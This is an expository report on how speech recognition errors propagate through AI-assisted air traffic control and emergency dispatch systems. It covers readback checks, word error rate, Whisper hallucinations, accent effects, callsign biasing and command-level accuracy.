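# Speech recognition errors in AI-assisted safety-critical voice communication

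## Spoken safety messages and the software that listens to them

Air traffic controllers, emergency dispatchers and many call-centre agents do their work by voice. One person acts on what another says, and if the words are garbled or misheard, people can die. Software now processes many of these conversations. A speech recogniser turns the speech into text (automatic speech recognition, or ASR), other programs extract the meaning of the text, and a language model or some simpler program turns the result into advice for the operator, meaning the controller, dispatcher, call-taker or agent who has to act.

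Speech recognisers and people both get words wrong, but a person who half-hears a number often notices and asks. When a program receives the wrong number as text, nothing in the text shows that the number was in doubt, and the program can return fluent, confident advice about the wrong runway or street. This section uses real exchanges to explain how that happens, first as people conduct them and then as a chain of programs would process them.

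### An instruction on the radio

Many aircraft share one radio frequency, so a controller begins each instruction with a callsign, the spoken name of the aircraft being addressed. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (Chung, 2026) discusses a recorded exchange in which a controller tells "easy six nine four one" to descend to flight level one one zero, which is about 11,000 feet. The pilot answers with the right callsign but the wrong level, saying "descending flight level one three zero". The two levels are 2,000 feet apart, and another aircraft may be flying between them.

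The pilot's repetition of an instruction, called the readback, is meant to expose this kind of slip. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, requires it for the safety-related parts of any spoken instruction. *ATC Clearance*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, lists what pilots must always repeat: route clearances, levels, headings, speeds, altimeter settings, and any instruction to enter, cross, land on or hold short of a runway. The controller must listen to the readback and correct any discrepancy at once. This check is called the hearback, and a wrong readback left uncorrected is a hearback error. Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017) point out in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* that after such an error, nobody knows whether the pilot merely misspoke or is about to fly to the wrong level.

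Pilots must read some instructions back to the controller. Replying only "Roger" confirms that a message arrived but doesn't let the controller check what the pilot heard. In an example exchange in *Air Traffic Control* (2025), the rulebook that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues to US controllers, a pilot told to hold short of a runway replies only "Roger", and the controller has to demand the readback.

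Other habits add redundancy to the sound itself. The FAA's *Section 4. Radio and Interphone Communications* prescribes "tree" for three, "fife" for five and "niner" for nine. Controllers must stress the differing digits when two callsigns on the frequency sound alike, and they may repeat a number in another form. According to the FAA's *Section 2. Radio Communications Phraseology and Techniques*, a pilot who is unsure whom a clearance was for should ask by saying "verify clearance for" and the full callsign. These practices use up airtime on a busy frequency, evidently to guard against mishearing. The later section on controllers and pilots covers how often the checks fail.

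### A call for an ambulance

People who call an ambulance service have no standard phraseology and usually no practice. In *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls*, Kirby, Voss and colleagues (2024) examined calls to an English ambulance service about patients who were alive when the call began but whose hearts stopped before they reached hospital. They transcribed the openings with every pause, stammer and overlap, which ordinary transcripts leave out.

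In one call, the call-taker asks whether the patient is breathing. After 0.7 seconds, the caller stammers several times and then says "yeah e's breathing". The call-taker hesitates and asks again, and the caller replies that he is breathing and that he passed out. Kirby and colleagues think the caller might have delayed because they wanted to explain the emergency first, or because there was a real problem with the patient's breathing, and they credit the call-taker with noticing the delay.

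In another call, the call-taker asks whether the patient is breathing normally. After a pause and a false start, the caller says "yes", then "well", then explains that the woman has been sick in bed all week and has just fallen off the toilet. This call-taker takes the "yes" at face value and asks whether she is awake. The script may not include another question about her breathing. A transcript of the words alone would show a "yes" in both answers.

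The sound also matters for a medical reason. Many patients gasp in the minutes after the heart stops, and callers easily mistake this gasping, called agonal breathing, for normal breathing. In *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?*, Perera, Riou and colleagues (2025) sorted callers' descriptions from Western Australian calls that the service treated as cardiac arrests. Seven of their categories concern noise alone, including gasping, gurgling and snoring. Many callers who said the patient was breathing also said, within the same opening minutes, that the patient was not. Two callers told the call-taker to listen to the patient.

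In the interview study *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival*, an experienced call-taker described callers who report snoring or gasping "like a fish" but still count it as breathing. Many call-takers preferred to treat doubtful breathing as no breathing. They would rather start resuscitation and stop if it proved unnecessary than wait until they were certain.

### From sound to screen

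Engineers have usually built the software as a cascade, a chain of separate programs in which each works only on the previous program's output. The table traces the radio instruction and the first ambulance answer through such a chain. Both columns are simplified, and the ambulance column is hypothetical, since Kirby and colleagues studied people and ran no software on the call.

| Stage | The controller's instruction | The ambulance caller's answer |
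|---|---|---|
| Audio | A voice on a noisy radio channel | Silence, a stammer, "yeah e's breathing" |
| Speech recogniser | easy six nine four one descend flight level one one zero | yeah he's breathing |
| Extraction of meaning | Intent: descend. Slots: callsign easy 6941, level 110 | Intent: answer the breathing question. Slot: breathing, yes |
| Language model or classifier | Comparison with the pilot's readback | Choice of a priority |
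| Operator's screen | An alert, or nothing | A priority level |
| Action | The controller corrects the pilot or turns to the next aircraft | The dispatcher sends an ambulance at that priority |

Only the recogniser receives the sound. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) explain in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* that it combines evidence in the audio with language patterns from its training data to produce a probable sequence of words. A recogniser can produce several candidate transcripts, each with a likelihood attached. For a level spoken through static, the candidates might be "one one zero" and, almost as likely, "one three zero". A plain cascade passes on only the most likely transcript, so the software that follows receives neither the alternatives nor any indication that the likelihoods were close.

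The sound also stops there, including pauses, tone and background sounds. Hesitations that have a spelling may disappear too. Chung left the filler "ah" out of the training labels because the recogniser then made fewer errors on the other words. That is sensible for reading flight levels, but on the ambulance call it could delete the stammer that preceded the second question. Harrington and colleagues instead picked a recogniser whose makers advertise that it keeps filled pauses.

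Next, a program fills in a form from the text. The form records the intent, which is the kind of act the utterance performs, such as an instruction to descend or a request for an ambulance, and slots, which are the details that complete it, such as a callsign, runway, address or dose. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) describes a full cascade of this type. A language model maps each transcript onto a fixed vocabulary of instructions and readbacks, and a grammar forces its output into the right format. At each step the model keeps only the most probable continuation, so any alternative readings of the text are lost, as the recogniser's were. If a transcript fits nothing in the vocabulary, the system treats it as uninterpretable and discards it.

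Another module compares the callsign with the aircraft that surveillance shows in the area. The cascade can correct a mishearing at this step because the surveillance data doesn't come from the audio. If no aircraft matches, the system keeps the callsign only when the controller and pilot both used it consistently. Otherwise it discards the message.

The effect of discarding messages that make no sense depends on which message is lost. One rule in this system requires a matching readback within thirty seconds of a descent instruction. If the system discards the readback, the rule is violated and the controller gets an alarm, which he or she can investigate. But the rule never applies if the instruction itself is discarded, so it cannot catch a wrong readback.

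The program that produces the advice may receive very little information. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) reproduces the prompt used to test language models as police dispatchers. The model gets the time, the caller's location and the words of the call, and must answer with one of five priority levels "and nothing else". The prompt includes no measure of uncertainty, and the answer format doesn't allow the model to give one. In an overview for emergency centres, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes simpler tools that transcribe calls live, pick out keywords and give the call-taker a written alert. CISA presents them as a way to speed up call entry and dispatch. The section on dispatch covers how widely 911 centres use them.

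Chen and colleagues at MITRE, a US research organisation, asked ten retired controllers what an automatic readback checker should display. The options included the raw recognised text, a confidence score (a number for how likely the recogniser is to be right) and audio playback. The controllers considered none of these essential. They wanted the callsign, the difference between instruction and readback, and an audible alert. This is understandable, since a busy tower has no time for replays. But such a display looks the same whether the recogniser's confidence was high or low.

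Controllers and call-takers still hear the voice in their headsets. The loss is worse for anyone who works only from the screen, such as a dispatcher or supervisor who was never on the line.

### Counting the errors

The standard measure of a recogniser is the word error rate (WER). A person first writes a reference transcript of what the speaker actually said. Software then aligns the recogniser's output with it and counts three kinds of difference:

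WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words substituted, D the number deleted, I the number inserted, and N the number of words in the reference. Harrington and colleagues give the example of a four-word reference, "I was at home". "He was at home" contains one substitution, "I was home" one deletion, and "I was not at home" one insertion, so each scores 1/4, or 25%.

For a detective, one of the three transcripts names a different person, one is harmless and one destroys an alibi. WER does not reflect these differences because it counts every wrong word equally, so a wrong digit in a flight level counts the same as "descending" in place of "descend". Calculating WER also requires a reference transcript, which nobody has during the call. The operator therefore cannot look up the WER of the sentence on the screen, even if the developer has published one for the recogniser.

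### Silent errors

A silent error is a recognition error that reaches the operator or the next program with nothing marking it as doubtful. If the recogniser outputs "one one zero" for the pilot who read back one three zero, the checker compares 110 with 110, finds a match and displays nothing. The wrong digit hides the pilot's mistake, so a controller who relies on the checker has no reason to intervene.

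Such an error can stay hidden because a recogniser produces real words in a plausible order, and flight level 130 is a valid flight level. Harrington and colleagues found that the recogniser had produced text for most of the stretches of speech that they could not make out themselves. The rest were missing from the transcript, with no gap or mark to show where they had been.

A recognition error can also stay hidden because the later stages work without the audio. A person who doubts a transcript can go back to the recording. A language model that receives only text can at best detect that the text is odd, and a wrong "one three zero" looks normal. People who check the end product can face the same limitation. Harrington and colleagues warn that when software summarizes a conversation, the human check may cover only the summary.

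Recognition errors can be mistaken for errors by the language model or the operator. Suppose that a language model gives a call too low a priority because the recogniser dropped the word "not". The log shows a transcript and a priority. If an investigator finds that they agree, the fault seems to lie with the operator who accepted the advice. If they agree less well, it seems to lie with the language model. Either way, the recognition error goes unnoticed until somebody plays the recording. A count of "language model errors" or "operator errors" may therefore include untraced recognition errors. This argument is based on how the systems work and doesn't establish how often such misattribution happens.

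### Models that take the audio directly

The obvious remedy is to give a speech language model the audio itself instead of a transcript made by another program. In principle, the model can then use a stammer or a gasp in the background, and it isn't limited to the one candidate wording that a separate recogniser selected.

In practice the gain is less certain. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the speech language models it tested hold acoustic information but leave it largely unused, so they can behave much like a cascade. Some systems also reintroduce the transcript by design. Chung's speech language model first transcribes the exchange and then, in a separate step, tags callsigns, commands and values in that transcript, so any digit lost in transcription is also missing when the model tags values.

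The two designs may also make different kinds of errors. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) compares them on noisy speech. In its examples, the cascade passed misheard words on to the language model, while the speech language model could often recover the intended request from the sound. In one case, though, the speech language model got the intent right but replaced the value "rap" with "rock". That error is a nuisance in a music player, but the equivalent in a control tower would be a correct instruction to descend with the wrong level.

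A speech language model that goes straight from audio to answer also leaves no transcript to check. *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain*, a 2026 paper on voice advice for farmers, rejects this approach partly because WER is undefined without a transcript, so only the answer can be scored. A cascade discards the sound but leaves a written record at each step, which an investigator can compare with the recording.

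## How speech recognition gets words wrong

A speech recogniser chooses words based on how well they match the sound and how likely they are in the language. Clear sound largely determines the output, but when the sound is weak, the recogniser relies mainly on which words are likely, so its mistakes read like ordinary language.

### Choosing the most probable words

Motlicek, Prasad and colleagues, in *Automatic Speech Analysis Framework for ATC Communication in HAAWAII*, set out the calculation for HAAWAII, a European project that built recognisers for air traffic control in London and Iceland. If S is the sound and W is a possible sequence of words, the recogniser looks for the W with the highest P(W | S), the probability of those words given that sound. Bayes' rule splits this into two parts:

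P(W | S) ∝ P(S | W) × P(W)

An acoustic model, trained on recordings with transcripts, estimates P(S | W), which is how well the sound fits the words. A language model, trained on text, estimates P(W), which is how likely the words are before any sound arrives. HAAWAII's language model consists of statistics on three-word sequences and is far simpler than the large language models that give advice at the end of a cascade.

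*Customization of Automatic Speech Recognition Engines for Rare Word Detection* (Bhattacharjee, Motlicek and colleagues) illustrates the effect with "balad" and "barmen", two waypoints, which are named positions that controllers use to direct aircraft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "balad" is twenty times as common in the training text. If a controller says "barmen" over a clear channel and the sound fits "barmen" a hundred times better, "barmen" wins by five to one. If static makes the sound fit "barmen" only twice as well, "balad" wins by ten to one, even though "barmen" still fits the sound better.

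Newer recognisers merge the two models into one network, but the trade-off remains. Whisper, a free recogniser from OpenAI, learned language patterns from 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. The newest designs pass the audio to a language model already trained on text alone. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared nine old and new recognisers and found that strong language modelling usually helps. The larger of two Qwen3-ASR models, which are of the newest kind, had a WER of 4.7% on clean recordings and 7.4% when the noise was as loud as the speech. But the language patterns that help a recogniser restore a partly lost "descend flight level" can also lead it to replace a rare name with a common one.

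### Substitutions, deletions and insertions

Harrington and colleagues studied how a variant of Whisper transcribed recordings of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester chatting in a quiet room, each wearing his own microphone. The recogniser made 1,341 errors, about 10% of the transcripts, even though the recordings should have been easy to transcribe. Substitutions made up 59% of the errors, deletions 37% and insertions 4%.

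Most of the substituted words sounded like the spoken ones, and 88.5% of the substitutions changed the meaning. About half made no sense in context, such as "You sport less time" for "You support Leicester", so a reader has some chance of noticing them. The more dangerous substitutions, 26.5% of the total, changed the meaning but still made sense and sounded like the original, such as "I didn't look at that" for "I did look at that".

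In one deletion, the recogniser dropped eleven seconds of speech, around fifty words. Most insertions were small grammatical words that tidied up a sentence, but the recogniser also changed "York" to "New York".

The mix of errors depends on the recogniser as well as the audio. Srivastava, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication*, ran several recognisers on Chicago police radio without adapting them to it. On one set of recordings, Whisper large-v3 and a version of NVIDIA's Parakeet had almost the same WER, 51.4% and 50.8%. But for every hundred words spoken, Whisper inserted 14 words and deleted 11, while Parakeet inserted 3 and deleted 28. A dispatcher reading Whisper's transcript would see many words that nobody said, while one reading Parakeet's would miss more than a quarter of the message.

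### Text invented from silence and noise

Some insertions are whole sentences with no basis in the audio, usually called hallucinations. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to them. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026), Koenecke's team ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from recordings made for research on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of the inventions were harmful, for instance because they described violence. In one of Koenecke's (2024) examples, a speaker says that a boy was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed this and then added text about a "terror knife" and the killing of a number of people.

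Transcripts of speakers with long pauses contained more invented text. Zolkepli explains that the part of Whisper that produces the text is a language model, trained to produce fluent text. When the audio contains no speech, the model can rely only on its predictions of which words are likely to come next. Whisper has no word to mark silence, so it can only stop producing text, which it does badly.

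How often Whisper produces text from audio without speech depends heavily on the test. In Zolkepli's test of 42 clips of room tone, Whisper large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of the clips and at least a full stop for all of them. An earlier test described in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) found a rate of 40.3% on non-speech inputs for the same model. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.9% on another collection. Altering the model's internal activity as it ran cut that rate to 27.3%, but slightly reduced accuracy on real speech.

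Newer recognisers invent text less often, but they still do it. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR wrote text for 25.2% of noise-only files and FunASR for 29.3%, against 4.5% for a model trained to register uncertainty in the signal. Inventions are rare when someone is speaking. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) tested five recent models on five kinds of audio and found invented text in fewer than 0.6% of samples in most cases, and in about 1.8% at most. Whisper also remains in wide use. Zolkepli counted about 4.6 million downloads of large-v3 a month, eight times as many as for its nearest open rival.

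Training a model to output nothing when no one is speaking can make it miss real speech. One Malay version of Whisper, trained partly on non-speech audio, produced text for only 16.7% of the silent clips. But it recovered 41.1% of a set of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the standard large-v3, and returned nothing for 58% of clips in which a sound or word was repeated. Missing repeated words could matter in an emergency, because a pilot in distress says "mayday" three times. Zolkepli got better results by also training on recordings of people saying the phrases that Whisper tends to add when no one has said them. The best model produced text for 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but it still produced text for 47.8% of a harder set of real recordings without voices.

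Another common remedy is a separate program that detects speech and passes only the parts that contain it to the recogniser. This detector also makes mistakes, and any speech it misses never reaches the recogniser. On 6.8 hours of air traffic recordings, the simple detector that HAAWAII used for live processing missed 6.2% of the speech.

### The channel and the words

Traditional telephone lines and aviation radio carry a narrow band of frequencies, up to roughly 3,400 hertz. Much of the sound that distinguishes "s" from "f" is above that limit. Vowels survive better, but they don't help much in telling "five" from "nine" because both words have the same vowel. Air traffic controllers say "niner" for "nine", which helps distinguish the two by adding a syllable that the channel can carry.

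Missing sound causes more errors than noise or echo. A pilot who presses the transmit button late, or releases it early, cuts off part of the message. Ginjala and colleagues approximated such losses by blanking out 30% of each recording in several chunks. This raised the word error rate of the larger Qwen3-ASR model from 4.7% to 33.9%, while strong echo raised it only to 5.0%. The gaps often caused Whisper to repeat the same words over and over, and these loops made up 86% of the words it inserted. Recognisers built on large language models inserted far fewer words, but their transcripts still lacked the missing speech.

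Overlapping voices also cause errors. Two transmissions on one radio frequency can interfere with each other, so police officers and pilots have to take turns. Callers don't have to, and bystanders may be shouting in the background. Even when people take turns, the software may have to work out who spoke, or it might mistake a pilot's readback for a controller's instruction. In HAAWAII, the best program correctly distinguished controllers from pilots in 96% of the London test utterances and 93% of the Icelandic ones.

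Fast talkers shorten words until little of them is left. Harrington and colleagues point to pronouns, which people often reduce to a single weak vowel. In one of their examples, "he's getting towards his thirties" was transcribed as "it's going to all just us that". Motlicek and colleagues found pilots' speech considerably harder to recognise than controllers'. They cite a finding that even human transcribers have about twice as much trouble with pilots, because of their poorer audio, faster speech and accents.

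Numbers and names matter most in these conversations, and context does little to correct errors in them. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the ten digits make up about 40% of the words that controllers and pilots speak. A language model can predict that a number will follow "flight level", but it has little basis for choosing 110 over 130. Most names are too rare for the model to predict. About 550 words make up 95% of what is said on US frequencies, but there are nearly 10,000 spoken airline names and more than 10,000 waypoints worldwide, and some of these names change every month.

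Speech recognisers can also get familiar names wrong. The one that Harrington and colleagues tested got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13. Its errors for "Bradford" included "Brazil" and "profile". A dispatcher who has seen the software spell a street name correctly once can't assume it will do so again.

### Accent, dialect and distress

Error rates differ between groups of speakers even when everyone reads the same sentences. In one US collection of such recordings, Ginjala and colleagues found that all nine recognisers made the most errors with Black speakers. The most accurate recogniser had a word error rate (WER) of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers, a gap that differences in vocabulary cannot explain.

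A bigger model isn't always more accurate. Whisper large-v3 had a higher error rate than the much smaller Whisper-small on Indian-accented English, 19.0% against 17.6%, because it inserted so many words that the speakers hadn't said. These insertions made up half of its errors with these speakers. The five recognisers built on large language models inserted far fewer words on the same recordings.

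Noise and silence can also raise error rates much more for some accents than for others, which tests on clean audio don't show. With moderate noise, the larger Qwen3-ASR model's WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian-accented speakers but barely changed for Canadian speakers. Adding silence equal to a quarter of the recordings' length multiplied Whisper-small's WER for African-accented speakers by 4.2, again with little effect for Canadians. Emergency lines have a lot of noise and silence, so a buyer would need results by accent under those conditions. The section on dispatch discusses an equity warning from Seattle.

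Dialect changes words and grammar as well as pronunciation. Madden, Stone and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription*, collected about 42 hours of Jamaican songs with transcripts. Untuned Whisper Large had a WER of 89%. Whisper Medium had a WER of 40% after training on 20 hours of the songs and 30% after 40 hours. The improvement is large, but the untuned and trained results come from different models, and singing with a band differs from speaking on a telephone.

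Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan (2025), in *TRIDENT*, a design for Caribbean emergency services, argue that a caller's distress makes speech recognition less accurate. Speakers of Caribbean English often move between a standard form and a creole. Keeping to the standard form takes mental effort, so a frightened caller may slip into the creole, which recognisers handle worst. Distress also changes the voice. The paper cites recordings from cockpits and 911 calls in which average pitch rose from about 124 to 200 hertz during life-threatening emergencies. Both steps of the argument are plausible, but Galbraith and colleagues haven't yet tested the design on real emergency calls, and the pitch figures don't measure recognition errors.

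Dictation systems that perform equally well on normal speech can differ widely on whispering, which a caller hiding from an intruder might have to do. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared commercial systems on English read in quiet conditions, with a fan on, and in a whisper. In quiet conditions, Zoom's system and OpenAI's GPT-Live had nearly equal word error rates (WER), at 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered speech, Zoom's WER was 34.7% and GPT-Live's was 8.8%. Nearly all of the difference came from missing words. The sample was small, and the true gap on whispered speech could be anywhere from about 10 to 52 percentage points.

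### Error rates by kind of audio

The lowest word error rates (WERs) on real air traffic speech come from recognisers tuned to one place. *Early Callsign Highlighting using Automatic Speech Recognition*, by Shetty, Helmke and colleagues, reports a WER of 5.1% on operational recordings from the London approach area. Motlicek and colleagues got 7.5% on their own London test set. Before training on any local recordings, their recogniser had a WER of 28.3%, even though it had been trained entirely on air traffic speech. One hour of London recordings reduced this to 23.0%, four hours to 18.4% and thirteen hours to 13.9%.

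Police radio is harder to transcribe. Srivastava and colleagues reached an error rate of 27.3% in Chicago after tuning. In *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio*, Chaparala, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for human transcripts by using recognisers to transcribe unlabelled police audio. They used a language model to discard transcripts that seemed implausible, then trained the recognisers on the rest. This improved Qwen3-ASR only modestly in both Chicago and Baltimore.

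| Audio | Year | Recogniser | WER | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated controller speech | 2026 | Speech language model, tuned | 1.2% | Chung |
| London approach | 2022 | Tuned | 5.1% | Shetty and colleagues |
| Iceland, en-route traffic | 2023 | Tuned | 12.4% | Motlicek and colleagues |
| Czech-accented air traffic, public recordings | 2026 | Speech language model, tuned | 16.7% | Chung |
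| Chicago police radio | 2024 | Tuned on human transcripts | 27.3% | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Chicago police radio | 2026 | Qwen3-ASR, before and after self-training | 34.4%, 30.5% | Chaparala and colleagues |
| Baltimore police radio | 2026 | Qwen3-ASR, before and after self-training | 36.1%, 35.0% | Chaparala and colleagues |
| Jamaican songs | 2025 | Whisper Large untuned; Whisper Medium tuned | 89%; 30% | Madden and colleagues |

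These figures cannot be used to rank the recognisers, because the recordings and counting rules differ. Chung excluded utterances of fewer than four words from the Czech-accented test because they can distort the WER. This is reasonable for comparing models, but very short replies are common on the radio.

The rules for counting errors can by themselves change a measured word error rate (WER) by several percentage points. The same untuned model, Whisper large-v3, had a WER of 50.8% on Chicago police radio in a 2024 study and 43.5% in a 2026 study by Chaparala and colleagues. The 2026 study used a smaller sample of the recordings and converted "ten four", "10-4" and "104" to a single form before counting errors, which Chaparala and colleagues say lowers the WER substantially.

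Human transcribers also disagree about what is said on police radio. When several people transcribed the same Chicago recordings, the median WER between a professional transcriber and the others was 25.9%, and 28.9% for the remaining transcribers. Transcribers marked at least part of about 13% of the utterances as unintelligible. The tuned recogniser's WER of 27.3%, more than one error for every four words, is therefore close to human performance, although the people had the advantage of hearing longer stretches of audio.

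### Moving a tuned recogniser to a new site

A speech recogniser that works well in one airspace can do much worse in another. The recogniser in DIAL, a German research project on a digital assistant for air traffic controllers, had a word error rate of 3.1% in earlier laboratory trials for the Vienna approach area, but 13.9% in the first trials for the Celle sector, a block of upper airspace over Germany. The recordings were generally clean. Bhattacharjee and colleagues blame the waypoint names, many of which were rare or absent in the recogniser's training data. It recognised 24 of the 443 that the speakers said.

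The errors spread to neighbouring words because a language model uses each word to predict those around it. Instructions to climb, which consist of standard words and numbers, were transcribed much more accurately than instructions containing local names. The researchers deliberately included many waypoints, so the test somewhat exaggerates the everyday effect, but an instruction to fly to a waypoint is still useless without the name.

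Distance also seems to matter on police radio. The tuned Chicago recogniser was almost as accurate in two dispatch zones that were absent from its training, with WERs of about 30%. But in preliminary experiments by Chaparala and colleagues, training a recogniser on another city's police radio could make it less accurate than giving it no extra training. So a published error rate from one control room is weak evidence of the error rate in another.

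### Steering the recogniser with a list

Retraining for every site is slow, but the operator's other systems often hold a list of words to expect. For example, radar shows which aircraft are in the area, so their callsigns are more likely to be spoken than others. Contextual biasing uses such a list to raise P(W) for the expected words. HAAWAII's recogniser produces a network of possible transcripts, and the software then raises the scores of those containing the callsign of an aircraft on radar. In the London test, this increased the share of callsigns recognised correctly from 86.7% to 93.3%.

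Shetty and colleagues report a similar gain on London recordings when surveillance data is used, from 82.7% to 93.8%. They apparently use the data later, when their software extracts the callsign from the finished transcript. For Icelandic controllers, the callsign error rate fell from 6.2% to 2.8%.

Rescoring can only promote a word that is already among the candidates. That probably explains why it raised the share of unfamiliar waypoints recognised in DIAL only from 5% to 9%. Changing the language model before recognition worked far better, and the recogniser then found 256 of the 443 waypoints.

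Biasing a recogniser towards the list can also make it write a listed callsign that the speaker didn't say. Suppose static obscures the last digit of "easy six nine four one" while easy 6947 is also on the frequency. An unbiased recogniser might write "easy six nine four", which matches no aircraft, but a biased one is more likely to complete the callsign and may wrongly choose easy 6947.

DIAL provides direct evidence of this effect, though for waypoints. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues combined both ways of boosting, the share of reported waypoints that were correct fell from 93% to 88%. They conclude that the boost was sometimes so strong that the software reported waypoints nobody had said. Even with boosting, the software was rarely right about instructions to fly directly to a waypoint, apparently because the long list gave it too many names to choose from.

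The evidence for callsigns is indirect. Motlicek and colleagues also tested an ideal case in which they boosted only the callsign the speaker had used. Accuracy in London was 96.1%, compared with 93.3% when they boosted every callsign on radar. Confusion with other callsigns on the list may explain part of that gap. Neither they nor Shetty and colleagues report how many of the remaining errors named a different aircraft on the list, which is the figure a controller would most need.

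Biasing also weakens any later check of callsigns against surveillance data, such as the one in Luvini and colleagues' cascade. If the recogniser was biased towards a list of callsigns from the same data, a wrong callsign from that list will pass the check.

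## How wrong words become wrong instructions

Word error rate (WER) counts every missing word equally, whatever its effect on the meaning. If a recogniser drops "not" from "do not cross the runway", it reverses the instruction but makes only one error. Dropping "good morning" from a controller's transmission counts as two errors, although it harms nobody.

A wrong digit usually doesn't change the type of instruction, so the aircraft still descends or turns, but to the wrong level or heading. If the digit belongs to the callsign, a correct instruction goes to the wrong aircraft.

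### Errors that matter and errors that don't

To test how well WER tracks harm, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, gave two clinicians 298 patient utterances, each with a faulty transcript. The utterances came from real follow-up calls after cataract surgery and mock consultations with a general practitioner. The clinicians judged whether reading only the transcript would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Most of the transcripts would not have, even though the average WER was 51%. By contrast, turning "there is some extra bleeding" into "there isn't some extra bleeding" changes one word in five and could hide a complication.

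WER and every other standard measure that Ellis and colleagues tried only weakly separated dangerous transcripts from harmless ones, although measures that compare meanings did somewhat better than those that compare words. Judging harm is also partly a matter of opinion. The two clinicians initially agreed on 79% of the utterances, and most of their disagreements were about whether an error had a minimal effect or none.

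Researchers have started to build measures that grade errors by their consequences. Ellis and colleagues tuned a prompt for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which then matched the clinicians' final verdicts in 90% of 50 test cases. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SITAR*, trained a much smaller model to grade whether an error changes only the wording, what a listener understands, or the eventual outcome. One of their examples is "depart at fifty" for "depart at fifteen". Both tools need a correct transcript for comparison, so they can help a buyer choose a recogniser but can't warn an operator during a call. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) argues that better metrics aren't enough and that developers should also measure how errors affect people in actual use. *Beyond WER* (2026) moves toward this by testing whether noise makes software underrate a patient's urgency, as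 the next section describes.

In air traffic control, speech recognition software can get more than nine words in ten right and still not reliably identify which aircraft an instruction is for. In 2018, Airbus ran a competition in which 22 teams transcribed air traffic recordings and picked out the callsigns. *The Airbus Air Traffic Control speech recognition 2018 challenge* (Pellegrini, Farinas and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best team had a word error rate (WER) of 7.6%, but an F1 score of only 82.4% for callsigns. F1 combines the share of callsigns that the software found with the share of its answers that were right, and a perfect score is 100%.

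### The odds of a wholly correct instruction

Suppose that a recogniser gets 5% of words wrong, about the rate of the best London system in the previous section, and that errors occur independently. The probability that it gets every word of a 12-word clearance right is 0.95^12, or 54%, so nearly half of such clearances would contain an error.

Real errors cluster, because a burst of static or an unfamiliar name tends to spoil several neighbouring words. In 100 clearances of twelve words each, a WER of 5% means 60 wrong words. If these were scattered singly at random, they would damage about 46 clearances, but groups of three at the same WER would damage only about 18.

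The odds are also better if errors in some words are harmless. If only eight of the twelve words matter and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of getting all eight right is 66%. But the important words are often harder to recognize. If those eight fail 7% of the time and the other four only 1%, the WER is still 5%, but the chance of a usable clearance falls to 56%.

Helmke, Shetty and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Speech Recognition And Understanding Performance in Air Traffic Control Domain*, compared this kind of arithmetic with real traffic. They counted a command as correct only if the software got the callsign, the type of command, the values and any conditions right. Commands at Prague averaged seven words, so a WER of 2.8% should have left at most 82% of them intact. The software got 96.6% right. At Vienna, where the WER was 5.1% and commands were shorter, the arithmetic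 predicted about 75% and the software got 89.9% right. With perfect transcripts, it got 98.5% right at Prague and 94.8% at Vienna, so misrecognition lowered accuracy by about two and five percentage points respectively.

That is good news for systems tuned to one airport, but the average hides large differences between types of command. Helmke and colleagues tested two recognisers on the Prague recordings, with WERs of 2.3% and 2.8%. Overall, the two got almost the same share of commands right, 96.5% and 96.6%. For instructions to fly directly to a waypoint, however, one got 95.1% right and the other 87.8%. For descents, the recogniser with the higher WER did slightly better. Depending on the recogniser, a controller who mostly sends aircraft to waypoints could therefore get much worse results than the overall figures suggest.

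The recogniser that used a list of callsigns had the higher WER, and at Vienna the list seems to have done more harm than good. The share of correct commands there fell from 89.9% to 88.6%. In one type of error, the controller clearly said "austrian two three one", but the recogniser wrote "austrian three three one" because only the second callsign was on the list.

### Comparing concepts instead of words

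The Prague and Vienna systems did better than the arithmetic implied, partly because they compared concepts (intents and slots) rather than strings of words. *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a controller reads out a frequency as "one one eight decimal seven zero zero" and the pilot answers "one eighteen seven". A program that compares words would report an error because the two versions have few words in common, but a program that first converts both to 118.700 finds that they agree. Converting to concepts also handles readbacks in which pilots give the callsign last, leave out "flight level" or answer two instructions in reverse order.

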